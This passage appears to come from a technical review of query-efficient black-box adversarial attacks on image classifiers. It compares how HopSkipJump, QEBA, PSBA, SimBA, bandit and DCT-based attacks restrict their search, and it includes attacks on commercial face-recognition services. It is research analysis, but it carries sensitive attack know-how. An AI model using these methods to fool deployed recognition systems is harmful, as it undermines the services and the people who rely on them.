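Haldar and colleagues object that this effect disappears if training continues to convergence. The trained weights then grow without limit, and the random starting values become negligible. Their own theorem, also for two-layer ReLU networks, assumes that the data form clusters, each with a small random shift across all d dimensions. The network learns to use these shifts to tell the clusters apart, so its off-manifold sensitivity comes from training.

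As the gap between the input dimension and the data's dimension grows, the upper bound on the off-manifold perturbation levels off in Euclidean length and goes to zero in the maximum norm. The maximum norm can shrink while the length stays fixed because the perturbation spreads over more values and changes each one less. Since both results are upper bounds, they don't prove that attacks along the manifold need larger changes.

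Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases the input dimension without adding information. Networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool, and the Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool them eventually levelled off. This is a cleaner test than raising the resolution, because the borders contain no fine detail for a network to learn.

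### A small search for a large region

A search can use fewer dimensions when its target has more. In d-dimensional space, a flat surface with m dimensions and a random subspace with k dimensions generally meet if m + k is at least d. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used this rule to measure class regions. They searched a random subspace through a CIFAR-10 training image for points that the network assigned to another class. Fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach an average probability of 50% for each class, so they estimated that the regions' effective dimension was above 3,000.

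Fort and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation, which makes the task much easier. If the boundary were flat, even a single random line would eventually cross it. When the perturbation size is limited, the √(d/k) law from the first view applies, and an attacker with 72 of 3,072 dimensions needs a perturbation about 6.5 times the margin. A large adversarial region therefore supports the first view only if it is also close to the image.

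They also found that networks more robust to ordinary image corruption had higher-dimensional regions, the opposite of the later trend for adversarial robustness. The two results concern different kinds of robustness and use different definitions of dimension, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they make it harder to treat high dimension as a defect in itself.

The third view, in which a few shared directions matter most, is harder to reconcile with the claim that high dimension causes the vulnerability. The two are logically compatible, as in the four-input example. If a linear classifier with equal weights on all values cuts the CIFAR-10 cube in half, each half has a participation ratio of about 3,071.6. The network in Melamed and colleagues' second theorem also has thousands of unused dimensions and a single line that works for every image.

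The conflict is over what a defender would have to change. If a few directions caused most of the vulnerability, making the network insensitive to them should be enough, even if the class regions still extended through thousands of other dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues instead conclude that a robust network needs class regions with far fewer dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could still build universal patterns after retraining VGG-F, which also suggests that removing a few directions is not enough.

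However, the drop in participation ratio to about 250 doesn't prove that thousands of directions changed. If 3,062 directions have a variance of 1 and ten have a variance of 100, the ratio is only about 160. A robust network's samples could still vary in every direction but have a low ratio because they vary much more in a few.

Leftover random weights poorly explain the other regularities that attackers use. Photographs vary mainly at low frequencies, so the directions in which they hardly vary are mostly high-frequency. Random weights in those directions would give the low-frequency subspace a concentration ratio below 1, but the noise test by Guo and colleagues implies a ratio above 1. Two networks with independent starting weights would also have nearly perpendicular universal directions, so an attacker could not learn one network's direction from the other. Shamir and colleagues leave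 the transfer of attacks between networks as an open problem and suggest that the shared shape of the image manifold may help explain it.

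## Does restricting the search save queries?

The four views differ on whether a smaller search should save queries. If any large subspace works equally well, as the first view holds, restricting the search should not reduce the number of queries needed to estimate gradients. If gradients are smooth or recur across images, an attacker who probes only the right directions should need fewer queries. The fourth view fits either outcome, because a class region can be large whichever way the gradients point. Decision-based attacks are a good test because they use most of their queries to estimate gradients.

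### Estimating a gradient from labels alone

A small step changes the label only near the decision boundary, so the attacker has to work there. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start with an image that the model already misclassifies and repeat three steps:

1. Search along the line from this image to the original, halving the interval each time, until reaching the boundary.
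2. Estimate the direction of the gradient at that boundary point.
3. Step in the direction that lowers the original class's score, which leads back into the misclassified region, and start again.

For the second step, the attacker draws B random directions uᵢ of length 1 and queries the model at x + δuᵢ, for a small δ. Let yᵢ be +1 if the model returns the original label and −1 if it does not. Since f is zero at the boundary, yᵢ is the sign of the slope along uᵢ, provided δ is small enough for curvature not to matter. The estimate is

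g = (1/B) Σ yᵢuᵢ.

Multiplying by yᵢ reverses the directions in which the score falls, so every term points uphill.

In the four-input example, the gradient is (2, 2, 1, 0). An attacker at the boundary who probes each value in turn gets an estimate proportional to (1, 1, 1, ±1), where the last sign is arbitrary because the score does not depend on the fourth value. This estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the gradient. An attacker who probes only the first two values uses half the queries and gets (1, 1, 0, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.94. Probing only the last two values gives 0.24.

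Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the average estimate points exactly along the gradient as δ shrinks to zero. Their bound on the error grows with δ²d², so they make δ proportional to 1/d.

### How accurate the estimate is

Li and colleagues built QEBA on HopSkipJump and changed how it draws the directions uᵢ. They take them from a search subspace V of dimension k instead of the whole space. Their theorem gives the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, assuming that the B directions are perpendicular to one another and that δ is very small. The derivation has four steps:

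1. Let aᵢ be the component of uᵢ along the gradient's projection onto V. The label reveals the sign of aᵢ, so yᵢuᵢ has a component of |aᵢ| in that direction.
2. The B terms are perpendicular and have length 1, so their sum has length √B. The cosine between the estimate and the projection is therefore Σ|aᵢ|/√B, which averages √B times the mean of |aᵢ|.
3. Each aᵢ behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in k dimensions. For large k, it is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√k, so the mean of |aᵢ| is about √(2/π)/√k, or 0.8/√k.
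4. The estimate lies in V, so its cosine with the full gradient is ρ times its cosine with the projection.

The expected cosine is therefore about

0.8ρ√(B/k).

Li and colleagues state only that the coefficient lies between 2/π (about 0.64) and 1. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact value for a related attack that searches the whole space, and that value also tends to 0.8. In practice, HopSkipJump and QEBA draw their directions independently. This makes little difference when B is far below k, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

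An attacker who sees scores can weight each direction by its slope, which removes the factor of 0.8. An attacker who sees only labels therefore needs π/2, or about 1.6, times as many probes for the same accuracy, plus the queries used to search for the boundary.

For a random subspace, ρ is about √(k/d). Substituting this gives 0.8√(k/d)√(B/k) = 0.8√(B/d), which is the accuracy of a search over the whole space. The subspace dimension k cancels out, so, as the first view predicts, an attacker gains nothing by choosing a small subspace at random.

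For a subspace that captures more of the gradient, the number of queries needed for a given accuracy falls by a factor of

ρ²d/k,

which is the concentration ratio. The saving can't exceed d/k, because ρ is at most 1. The NES attack by Guo and colleagues, which kept a quarter of the dimensions, could have saved at most a factor of 4. Its median query count fell by a factor of 1.8, which would correspond to an energy share of 45% if the whole saving came from better estimates. For the CLIP encoders that Nie and colleagues measured, the ratios of 1.0 to 2.1 imply anything from no saving to a twofold one.

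### Working through QEBA's figures

With d = 150,528 and B = 100, the formula gives a cosine of 0.8 × √(100/150,528), or about 0.02, for the whole space. Li and colleagues give the same figure. The variance formula from Ma and colleagues implies a standard deviation of 0.0016, so the attacker gets close to this accuracy every time.

Li and colleagues' subspace has k = d/16 = 9,408 and ρ = 0.5, so the formula gives a cosine of 0.5 × 0.8 × √(100/9,408), or about 0.04. This is twice the cosine from searching the whole space with the same number of queries. Reaching it without the restriction would take four times as many queries.

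However, Li and colleagues state that the cosine rises to around 0.06, and they kept this figure in the published conference version. It exceeds the upper bound in their own theorem, which is 0.052 even with a coefficient of 1. The standard deviation for this subspace is about 0.003, so chance doesn't explain the difference. A cosine of 0.06 would require ρ to be about 0.73, and the saving would then be a factor of 8.5. The published values of 0.06 for the cosine and 0.5 for ρ can't both be right, and the saving is fourfold only if ρ is 0.5.

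### The ceiling on a restricted estimate

*Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that no vector in the subspace V has a cosine with the gradient greater than ρ. At ρ = 0.5, three quarters of the gradient's energy lies outside V, and an attacker who stays inside V can never recover it.

With perpendicular probes, the accuracy can reach only 0.8ρ, or 0.4 in this case, because V contains only k perpendicular directions and the formula gives 0.8ρ at B = k. This limit is below ρ because the attacker learns only the sign of the slope in each direction. An attacker searching the whole space reaches the same accuracy when 0.8√(B/d) = 0.8ρ, so B = ρ²d, or about 37,600 queries for a single gradient estimate, and the unrestricted search is more accurate only with more queries than that.

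Independent probes have no such limit on their number, and their errors average out. A calculation that allows for overlap between the probes gives an expected cosine of about

ρ/√(1 + πk/(2B)).

This is 0.62ρ at B = k and approaches ρ as B increases. By this formula, the whole-space estimate overtakes QEBA's at about 59,000 queries.

Li and colleagues used 100 queries per estimate, so the ceiling hardly affects any single estimate. It could matter more over a whole attack. If the gradient stayed the same from step to step, the estimates would combine into one. After 10,000 queries, that combined estimate would have a cosine with the gradient of about 0.32 in the subspace and 0.20 in the whole space. The restricted attacker's advantage would shrink from a factor of 2 to 1.6.

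The missing energy also increases the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation in V to about 1/ρ times the margin, or twice the margin here. An attacker who wants the smallest possible perturbation and has enough queries should therefore eventually search more of the space.

### QEBA against HopSkipJump

Li and colleagues tried three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions. Two of them rely on smoothness. One consists of 56 by 56 patterns enlarged by bilinear interpolation, and the other is the low-frequency subspace.

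The third relies on recurring directions. Li and colleagues computed gradients on ImageNet images, averaged them over five surrogate models (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG16, WideResNet and GoogLeNet), and kept the top 9,408 principal components, the directions in which these gradients vary most. They used a randomized approximation because the matrix of gradients was too large to hold in memory.

The attacks targeted a ResNet-18. For each of 50 pairs of ImageNet images, the attacker had to make the model give the second image the first image's label while leaving the second image looking almost unchanged. Both attacks start from an image with the desired label and keep that label throughout, so an attack succeeds when it reduces the remaining perturbation below a threshold. The table shows success rates, with the mean squared errors converted to Euclidean lengths. The middle length, 12.3,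 is the threshold that Guo and colleagues used for the boundary attack.

| Perturbation length at most | Queries | HopSkipJump | Resized patterns | Low frequencies | Surrogate components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.8 | 5,000 | 76% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 12.3 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 12.3 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 12.3 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 3.9 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
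| 3.9 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces beat the unrestricted search at the two stricter thresholds. With 50 pairs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The largest differences between HopSkipJump and QEBA are well above this error, but most differences among the three subspaces are below it. QEBA's lead at a length of 3.9 also shows that the limit of 1/ρ times the margin was not yet an obstacle for most pairs.

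Li and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 that distinguished 100 people in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. At the strictest threshold and 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 76% of pairs, compared with 96% for both smooth subspaces and 90% for the surrogate components. By 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump had reached 90% and all three subspaces had reached 100%. They suggest that the face model was easier to attack because it had fewer classes.

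The surrogate components did not do best, even though an attacker who knew the target's gradients well enough could choose the subspace that held the most energy. Li and colleagues think they had too few gradients to find good components in 150,528 dimensions. They report using 280,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, which has only 50,000. If smoothness already accounts for most of the concentration at this subspace size, better components would not have helped much.

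Restricting the search cuts the number of queries about twofold, not fourfold. HopSkipJump reached a length of 3.9 on 28% of pairs after 20,000 queries, and QEBA with resized patterns reached it on 32% after 10,000. At a length of 12.3, the saving was slightly less than twofold.

A likely reason is that Li and colleagues gave both attacks 100 queries per estimate and the same rule for step lengths. The restriction then makes each estimate about twice as accurate, and a step of the same length makes roughly twice the progress. To get the fourfold saving, the attacker would have to cut B, the number of queries per estimate, to 25. Even then, returning to the boundary would take about 20 to 26 queries per step at the precision Zhang and colleagues describe, so the total would fall by a factor of only about 2.5.

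Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure, using one pair of images for each. These services receive 8-bit images, so rounding alters every probe. To account for this, they rounded each probe themselves and used the remaining change in the gradient estimate. On Face++, HopSkipJump's perturbation had shrunk little after more than 6,000 queries, while QEBA's became much smaller. These results show that QEBA can work on commercial services, but one pair per service is too few to estimate reliably how many fewer queries it needs.

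### Choosing the size of the subspace

Li and colleagues picked 9,408 dimensions by hand. A smaller subspace leaves fewer directions to probe but captures less of the gradient, so there should be a best size in between. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the estimate's accuracy that expresses this trade-off. If the boundary is flat near the image and V is linear, the best k is the one that maximises

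ρ(k) × (1 − Ck² ln(k/p)),

where ρ(k) is the captured length at size k, C is a constant between 0 and 1, and the bound holds with probability 1 − p. The first factor rises with k but never exceeds 1, while the second keeps falling.

The bound proves that a trade-off exists but is much too loose to find the best size. C is inversely proportional to the number of queries. For B = 100 and a 95% guarantee, the second factor becomes negative before k reaches ten. The proof bounds the sampling error in each of the k directions as if every probe could lie entirely along that direction, which greatly overstates the error. The bound also covers subspaces that produce some directions more often than others. Zhang and colleagues show that biasing the probes towards the true gradient helps an attacker.

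They found the best pattern size by trial. Starting with 7 by 7 patterns, they attacked ten validation pairs for ten steps with 100 probes per step, then doubled the resolution and repeated the attack until the average perturbation stopped shrinking. Testing four resolutions this way takes about 40,000 queries to the target model. The attacker only has to do this once per model, but it takes four times as many queries as the most that Zhang and colleagues allowed for a single image.

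Zhang and colleagues ran the search on nine networks for each of four datasets. On ImageNet, 56 by 56, the size Li and colleagues had chosen, was best for eight of the nine. On the other datasets, 28 by 28 was best for seven or eight of the nine. Zhang and colleagues describe 28 by 28 as the usual optimum, but they had enlarged the MNIST images from 28 by 28 pixels, and the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32, to 224 by 224. Enlarging an image adds no finer detail, so the result on these two datasets probably reflects the resizing.

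The formula for independent probes gives a rough estimate of the best number of dimensions to search. If the energy share grows as √(k/d), which matches the 25% that Li and colleagues found in a sixteenth of the dimensions, the gradient estimate is most accurate at k = 2B/π. That is 64 dimensions for a single estimate with 100 probes. If all 1,000 probes in a trial attack counted as one estimate, the best size would be about 640, close to a 14 by 14 pattern in three colours. Zhang and colleagues found larger optima, so the very lowest frequencies may hold less of the gradient than √(k/d) implies.

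Their full attack, PSBA, restricts the search and also draws its probes from a generative network trained on the gradients of the same five surrogate architectures that Li and colleagues used. The table compares PSBA with HopSkipJump and with QEBA's resized patterns on an ImageNet ResNet-18, again for 50 pairs. An attack succeeds if it reaches a length of at most 38.8.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA, resized patterns | PSBA |
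|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 24% | 54% | 54% |
| 3,000 | 54% | 68% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 74% | 90% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 100% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the trained generator and the search for the best size barely improved on plain resized noise. PSBA did better on other datasets such as MNIST, where it succeeded on 78% of pairs after 2,000 queries, compared with 60% for QEBA and 2% for HopSkipJump. The large gap between the restricted attacks and HopSkipJump is expected for a network trained only on images enlarged eightfold.

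The advantage over HopSkipJump on ImageNet shrinks from 30 percentage points at 2,000 queries to a few points at 10,000. Much of this is because success rates can't exceed 100%. At the stricter thresholds, which leave more room for improvement, Li and colleagues still found large differences after 20,000 queries. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to use because HopSkipJump's success rate on the ResNet-18 falls from 40% at 3,000 queries to 22% at 5,000. A success rate shouldn't fall as an attack continues, so the two figures probably come from different thresholds or runs.

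In another test on 100 ImageNet images, Zhang and colleagues counted the queries directly. When the attacker had to produce a particular label within a length of 38.8, HopSkipJump needed a median of 2,726 queries and PSBA needed 1,924, a factor of 1.4 fewer. When any wrong label would do and the limit was 3.9, HopSkipJump needed 1,305 and PSBA needed 486, a factor of 2.7 fewer.

These comparisons mix the effect of the restriction with the effect of what the generator has learned. Zhang and colleagues separated the two better in a further experiment. They took a generator that produced patterns at the full 224 by 224 resolution, whose attacks were among the weakest, and removed the high frequencies from its output. The attack improved considerably, although the generator had not changed.

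Learning a curved set of perturbations instead of a linear subspace did not help on ImageNet. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* proposes the curved set and derives conditions under which it should beat a linear one. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, two versions of this approach succeeded on 44% and 28% of ImageNet pairs after 2,000 queries, compared with 54% for QEBA's resized patterns.

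### Cheap searches without a chosen subspace

An attacker may also need fewer queries than d suggests without restricting the search at all. Researchers who study zeroth-order optimization, meaning optimization that uses only function values, usually prove that the cost is proportional to d. Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, replace d with an effective dimension that depends on how sharply the function curves in each direction. In its simplest form, it is the sum

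ED₁ = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_d,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of second derivatives, taken at the point where the sum is largest. For a convex function, they are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions.

The sum appears because an attacker who probes a random direction and moves along it can take a long step only if the function curves little on the way. The older analysis assumes that the function has its maximum curvature, L, in all d directions, so the sum is dL. If most directions are nearly flat, the true sum is much smaller and the attacker can take longer steps.

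For example, if 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 150,428 have a curvature of 0.0001, the effective dimension ED₁ is about 115, while dL is 150,528. For quadratic functions with a single minimum, Yue and colleagues prove that the number of queries scales with ED₁ instead of dL, which here lowers the upper bound on queries by a factor of about 1,300. They use an existing algorithm that probes the whole space and needs no information about which directions are flat.

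This could explain why unrestricted attacks sometimes succeed after only hundreds of steps, which Yue and colleagues cite as one motivation. But a network's score is not a quadratic function, and for general functions their bound still contains a term proportional to d, although that term matters less as the required accuracy increases. They also assume smooth second derivatives, which ReLU networks don't have.

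*Zeroth-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2022) gives a related result for solutions with at most k nonzero values. Under its assumptions, the number of queries can depend on k and the shape of the function but not on d. The closest case in image classification is an attack that can change only a few pixel values.

These results are not evidence that gradients concentrate, because effective dimension describes curvature rather than gradient direction. But curvature does affect how much an attacker gains from searching a subspace V. With one random probe per step, the best guaranteed progress is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient in V divided by the total curvature in V. A random subspace reduces both in proportion to k/d, so it again saves no queries. A low-frequency subspace saves queries only to the extent that it holds a larger share of the gradient's squared length than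 of the curvature. If the score curves most sharply in the directions where its gradients lie, an attacker using single probes could save much less than the concentration ratio suggests.

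## Attacks that fix a subspace in advance

An attacker with no surrogate model has to choose a subspace from general knowledge about images and networks. The usual choice is a smooth subspace, either tiled or low-frequency, because building one requires knowing only the size of the image. QEBA roughly halved the number of queries a label-only attack needed by using resized patterns. Several other attacks changed the search method along with the subspace, which makes the subspace's own contribution harder to determine.

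### Tiles in a bandit attack

The score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues relies on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives, as their tile-averaging test suggested, and that the gradient changes little from one step of an attack to the next. Along the paths of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

The attack borrows from bandit optimization, in which a player learns only the payoff of the action they chose. The attacker keeps a running guess v of the gradient and repeats three steps:

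1. Draw a random direction u and form two altered guesses, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Query the model after a small step along each, and shift v towards the one that raised the loss more.
3. Move the image a short way along v, and keep v for the next round.

With tiling, v has one number for each colour in each 6 by 6 tile, and the attacker enlarges it to full size before querying. For Inception-v3, this reduces v from 268,203 numbers to about 7,500. Every probe and step of the search lies in the tiled subspace.

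Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 10,000 images, using at most 10,000 queries per image. The query counts in the table are averages over the images on which NES succeeded.

| Attack | Failure rate, maximum norm | Failure rate, Euclidean norm | Queries, maximum norm | Queries, Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 34.4% | 1,735 | 2,938 |
| Bandit attack without tiles | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1,214 | 2,421 |
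| Bandit attack with tiles | 4.6% | 15.5% | 703 | 999 |

Tiling reduced the number of queries by a factor of 1.7 in the maximum norm and 2.4 in the Euclidean norm. Keeping the guess from step to step reduced it by factors of only 1.4 and 1.2. The last two rows differ only in the tiling, so this is good evidence that a subspace chosen in advance can save queries. Tiling also cut the failure rate by half or more, although part of the gradient lies outside the subspace. The attacks without tiles probably failed mostly because they ran out of queries.

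On VGG16 with a Euclidean budget, however, the tiled attack failed more often than NES, on 17.2% of images compared with 11.6%. Ilyas and colleagues reused the settings they had found for Inception-v3, so a different tile size might have worked better.

They also looked for a much stronger concentration, in which a few coefficients hold most of a gradient's energy. For 5,000 images, they measured the share of energy in the largest coefficients in three bases: single pixel values, wavelets, and the principal components of gradients. The gradients were not markedly sparse in any of these bases, even when the largest coefficients were chosen separately for each image, so tiling can rely on only moderate concentration.

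Ilyas and colleagues argue that an attacker can improve on NES only by knowing something about the gradient beforehand. They prove a bound on the difference between the NES estimate's inner product with the gradient g and that of the least-squares estimate, which is optimal for an unknown gradient. For 100 queries, the bound is 1.25‖g‖², which is too loose to be informative because the least-squares inner product is at most ‖g‖². The two estimates are still similar, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

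### qFool with low-frequency probes

*A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduced qFool, a label-only attack that assumes the boundary is nearly flat close to the image. The attacker adds random noise until the label changes, estimates the gradient at the boundary, then searches from the original image along the estimated direction. In the subspace version, the probes contain only the lowest 75 by 75 DCT frequencies, about 11% of the dimensions for a 224-pixel image. Liu et al. chose this size by attacking the same three networks on 250 training images, so an attacker who copied the procedure would need extra queries to the target.

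Every run ends with a changed label, so perturbation length is the useful comparison. After about 10,000 queries on each of 50 images, restricting the search to the subspace reduced the median length from 1.32 to 0.96 on VGG-19, from 3.9 to 2.5 on ResNet-50, and from 8.2 to 6.9 on Inception-v3. Nothing else in the algorithm changed, so the subspace accounts for the improvement.

If the boundary is flat, the perturbation's length is the margin divided by the cosine between the estimate and the gradient. For VGG-19, the formula for independent probes then predicts a length of about 1.0 without the restriction, fairly close to the measured 1.32. The drop to 0.96 corresponds to a concentration ratio of about 2.5. On the other two networks, the unrestricted perturbations were three to five times longer than predicted, so a ratio calculated this way would be unreliable.

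Searching only low frequencies saves queries because they contain more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same size does. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard instead attribute the gain to a fixed number of probes covering a small subspace more densely, but that is equally true of a random subspace, which saves no queries.

### SimBA, one direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, an attack that does not estimate gradients. It uses a set of perpendicular directions of length 1. The attacker picks an unused direction q at random and adds 0.2q to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise they try subtracting 0.2q, and if that fails too, they discard the direction. After T successful changes, the perturbation has length 0.2√T.

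In the pixel version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. This version can search all the dimensions and assumes only that the boundary is close enough that the exact direction matters little. SimBA-DCT assumes that networks are more sensitive to low frequencies. It starts with the lowest eighth of frequencies and adds another thirty-second whenever it runs out of directions. If these fractions apply to each axis, the first set contains 2,352 directions, or 1.6% of the dimensions.

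The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. In the targeted attacks, the attacker had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Attack | Average queries | Median queries | Average length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, pixels | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Any wrong label, DCT | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Targeted, pixels | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 | 100% |
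| Targeted, DCT | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

The attack used 1,665 queries on average, a figure that Dohmatob and colleagues mistakenly cite as a number of coordinates. At 0.2 per change, a perturbation of length 3.98 contains about (3.98/0.2)² = 396 changes, so a typical successful attack altered about 400 values, or 0.3% of the input. But 400 is not the dimension of a search subspace, because the attacker did not choose those values in advance and also tried others that it discarded.

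The restriction lowered the median number of queries by a factor of 1.6 for untargeted attacks and 1.4 for targeted ones, but it raised the average for targeted attacks because a few became much slower. Some images apparently have few useful low-frequency directions. At about 1.5 queries per direction, an attack tries the first 2,352 directions in about 3,500 queries. The typical targeted attack took more queries than that, so it also tried higher frequencies.

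On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, SimBA-DCT needed slightly more queries than the pixel version, averaging 353 instead of 322. Guo, Gardner and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's smaller images.

SimBA gains less from concentration than an attack that estimates gradients. With a linear score, each change lowers the score by 0.2 times the size of the derivative along q. The squared derivatives along the k directions in V add up to ρ²‖g‖², so a typical derivative has size ρ‖g‖/√k, compared with ‖g‖/√d over the whole space. The number of changes therefore falls by a factor of ρ√(d/k), which is the square root of the concentration ratio, and the perturbation's length falls by its fourth root. The untargeted medians imply a concentration ratio of about 2.6, and the lengths imply about 2.9.

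These estimates could be too high, because SimBA-DCT differs from the pixel version in more than frequency. A pixel step changes one value by a fifth of its range. A DCT step of the same length spreads over a whole colour channel and typically changes each value by less than a quarter of a level on the 0–255 scale, so the score is more likely to respond linearly. For one image, Guo, Gardner and colleagues found that 98% of DCT directions lowered the correct class's probability when either added or subtracted, compared with 73% of pixel directions. At those rates, the DCT attacker would make about 1.5 times as many useful changes per query, leaving aside any difference in how much each change lowers the probability.

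Guo, Gardner and colleagues did not report results for SimBA with every DCT frequency, which would separate the effect of spreading each step across the image from the effect of using low frequencies.

Most of SimBA's advantage over earlier attacks comes from its search method. In the same comparison, NES averaged 28,174 queries, 17 times as many as pixel SimBA, while restricting SimBA to low frequencies reduced its queries by only a further factor of 1.3. But the factor of 17 depends on how the researchers ran NES. Ilyas and colleagues, using NES with a limit of 10,000 queries, averaged only 2,193 on successful attacks against a ResNet-50.

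### Different searches in the same subspace

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, reran SimBA-DCT with its published code. The attack succeeded on 86.9% of ImageNet images, with an average of 2,111.7 queries and a perturbation length of 4.6. The original results were 97.8%, 1,283 queries and 3.06. They suggested that a difference in set-up, such as the choice of images, might explain the gap.

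A more likely explanation is that the rerun used Inception-v3, while the original figures are for ResNet-50. Guo, Gardner and colleagues had already found Inception-v3 noticeably harder to attack, with some images needing more than 10,000 queries. The rerun is therefore a useful result for Inception-v3, but it does not show that the original result was wrong.

Roith and colleagues also tested their own methods in a truncated DCT space. In their example, they kept the 28 lowest frequencies on each axis, which gives the same 2,352 dimensions. In consensus-based optimization, candidate perturbations move towards an average weighted in favour of the more successful ones, with random noise added for exploration. Consensus hopping instead draws a new group around that average at every step. Roith and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples and a smooth score, both consensus hopping and NES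 approximate gradient steps.

The table shows success rates with a Euclidean budget of 3.0. The last column averages over failed as well as successful attacks.

| Search method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Average queries, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 68.7% | 91.8% | 96.4% | 3,320 |
| Consensus hopping | 68.1% | 91.7% | 96.1% | 3,315 |
| Consensus-based optimization | 19.6% | 33.7% | 38.8% | 6,947 |
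| The same, varying one DCT coefficient at a time | 59.1% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 3,101 |

The success rate on ResNet-50 ranged from 34% to 92% with the same subspace. Changing only the noise raised consensus-based optimization's success rate from 34% to 77%, so a good subspace alone doesn't make an attack efficient. The experiment didn't include an ImageNet attack without the subspace restriction, so it doesn't measure how much the subspace helped.

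The ranking of the methods also depends on the task. Roith and colleagues searched low-resolution patterns with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05, which allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 19.4 and so made the task much easier. Nearly every attack on ResNet-50 succeeded, and consensus-based optimization needed about 250 queries on average, compared with 1,044 for NES.

Another of their experiments suggests that an attacker can gain more from structured steps than from fixing a small search space. Square Attack, an earlier method, adds random coloured squares to an image and keeps those that help. Roith and colleagues first described a perturbation by the positions and sizes of 50 squares, or 150 numbers. Consensus-based optimization then failed on 9.5% of images for ResNet-50. When they let it search the whole image space but added its noise as random squares, it never failed,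 and the average over all runs fell from 1,214 queries to 96. They also used a smaller group and adjusted one setting, which may have contributed to the improvement.

### Starting from the image's own frequencies

DPAttack, the label-only attack that Liu, Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, takes its starting direction from the image. The attacker divides the image into small blocks, applies the DCT to each, and measures how much each frequency's coefficient varies between blocks. They draw random coefficients with the same variances, transform them back into pixels and keep only the signs. The resulting pattern raises or lowers each pixel value by the same amount. Drawing it takes no queries, although choosing the block size automatically takes about 15 to 25 queries.

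Liu, Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that this start has positive expected alignment with the signs of the true gradient. The theorem assumes that the random pattern correlates with a stand-in for the gradient, and that the stand-in is close enough to the real one. But the attacker draws the pattern without knowing the gradient, and a pattern and its exact opposite are equally likely, so the average alignment must be zero, as it is for ordinary noise, and the theorem's assumption fails. Matching the image's frequencies can increase the size of the alignment, but can't make it positive on average.

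Only part of the starting pattern's measured advantage comes from frequency. On a ResNet-50, the pattern reached the boundary at an average maximum-norm distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise, a factor of 4.7. In Euclidean distance, the factor was only 1.7. Most of the difference between the two factors probably comes from keeping only the pattern's signs. A few extreme values determine the maximum norm of Gaussian noise, while a sign pattern changes every value by the full amount.

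The restriction also applies during the search. The attacker groups neighbouring values that have the same sign in the starting pattern and flips each group as a whole, beginning with large collections of groups and moving to smaller ones. On ImageNet, this leaves about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 groups for blocks of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, or between 4% and 13% of the dimensions. The groups have irregular borders, which the attacker fixes before the search begins. The attack splits groups only in rare cases on small images such as those in CIFAR-10.

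Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the start and the search separately, with at most 500 queries. The table compares their grouped search with an earlier one that repeatedly halves the list of pixel values. Each test used about 200 images, so the success rates have standard errors of around 3 percentage points.

| Start | Search | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
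| Gaussian noise | Halving | 52.5% | 16.5% |
| Every value raised equally | Halving | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| Block-DCT pattern | Halving | 75.5% | 28.5% |
| Gaussian noise | Grouped | 70.5% | 42.0% |
| Every value raised equally | Grouped | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| Block-DCT pattern | Grouped | 85.5% | 47.0% |

With the halving search, the block-DCT start did no better than a uniform change on the vision transformer and much worse on the robust network. It did clearly better only with the grouped search on the vision transformer.

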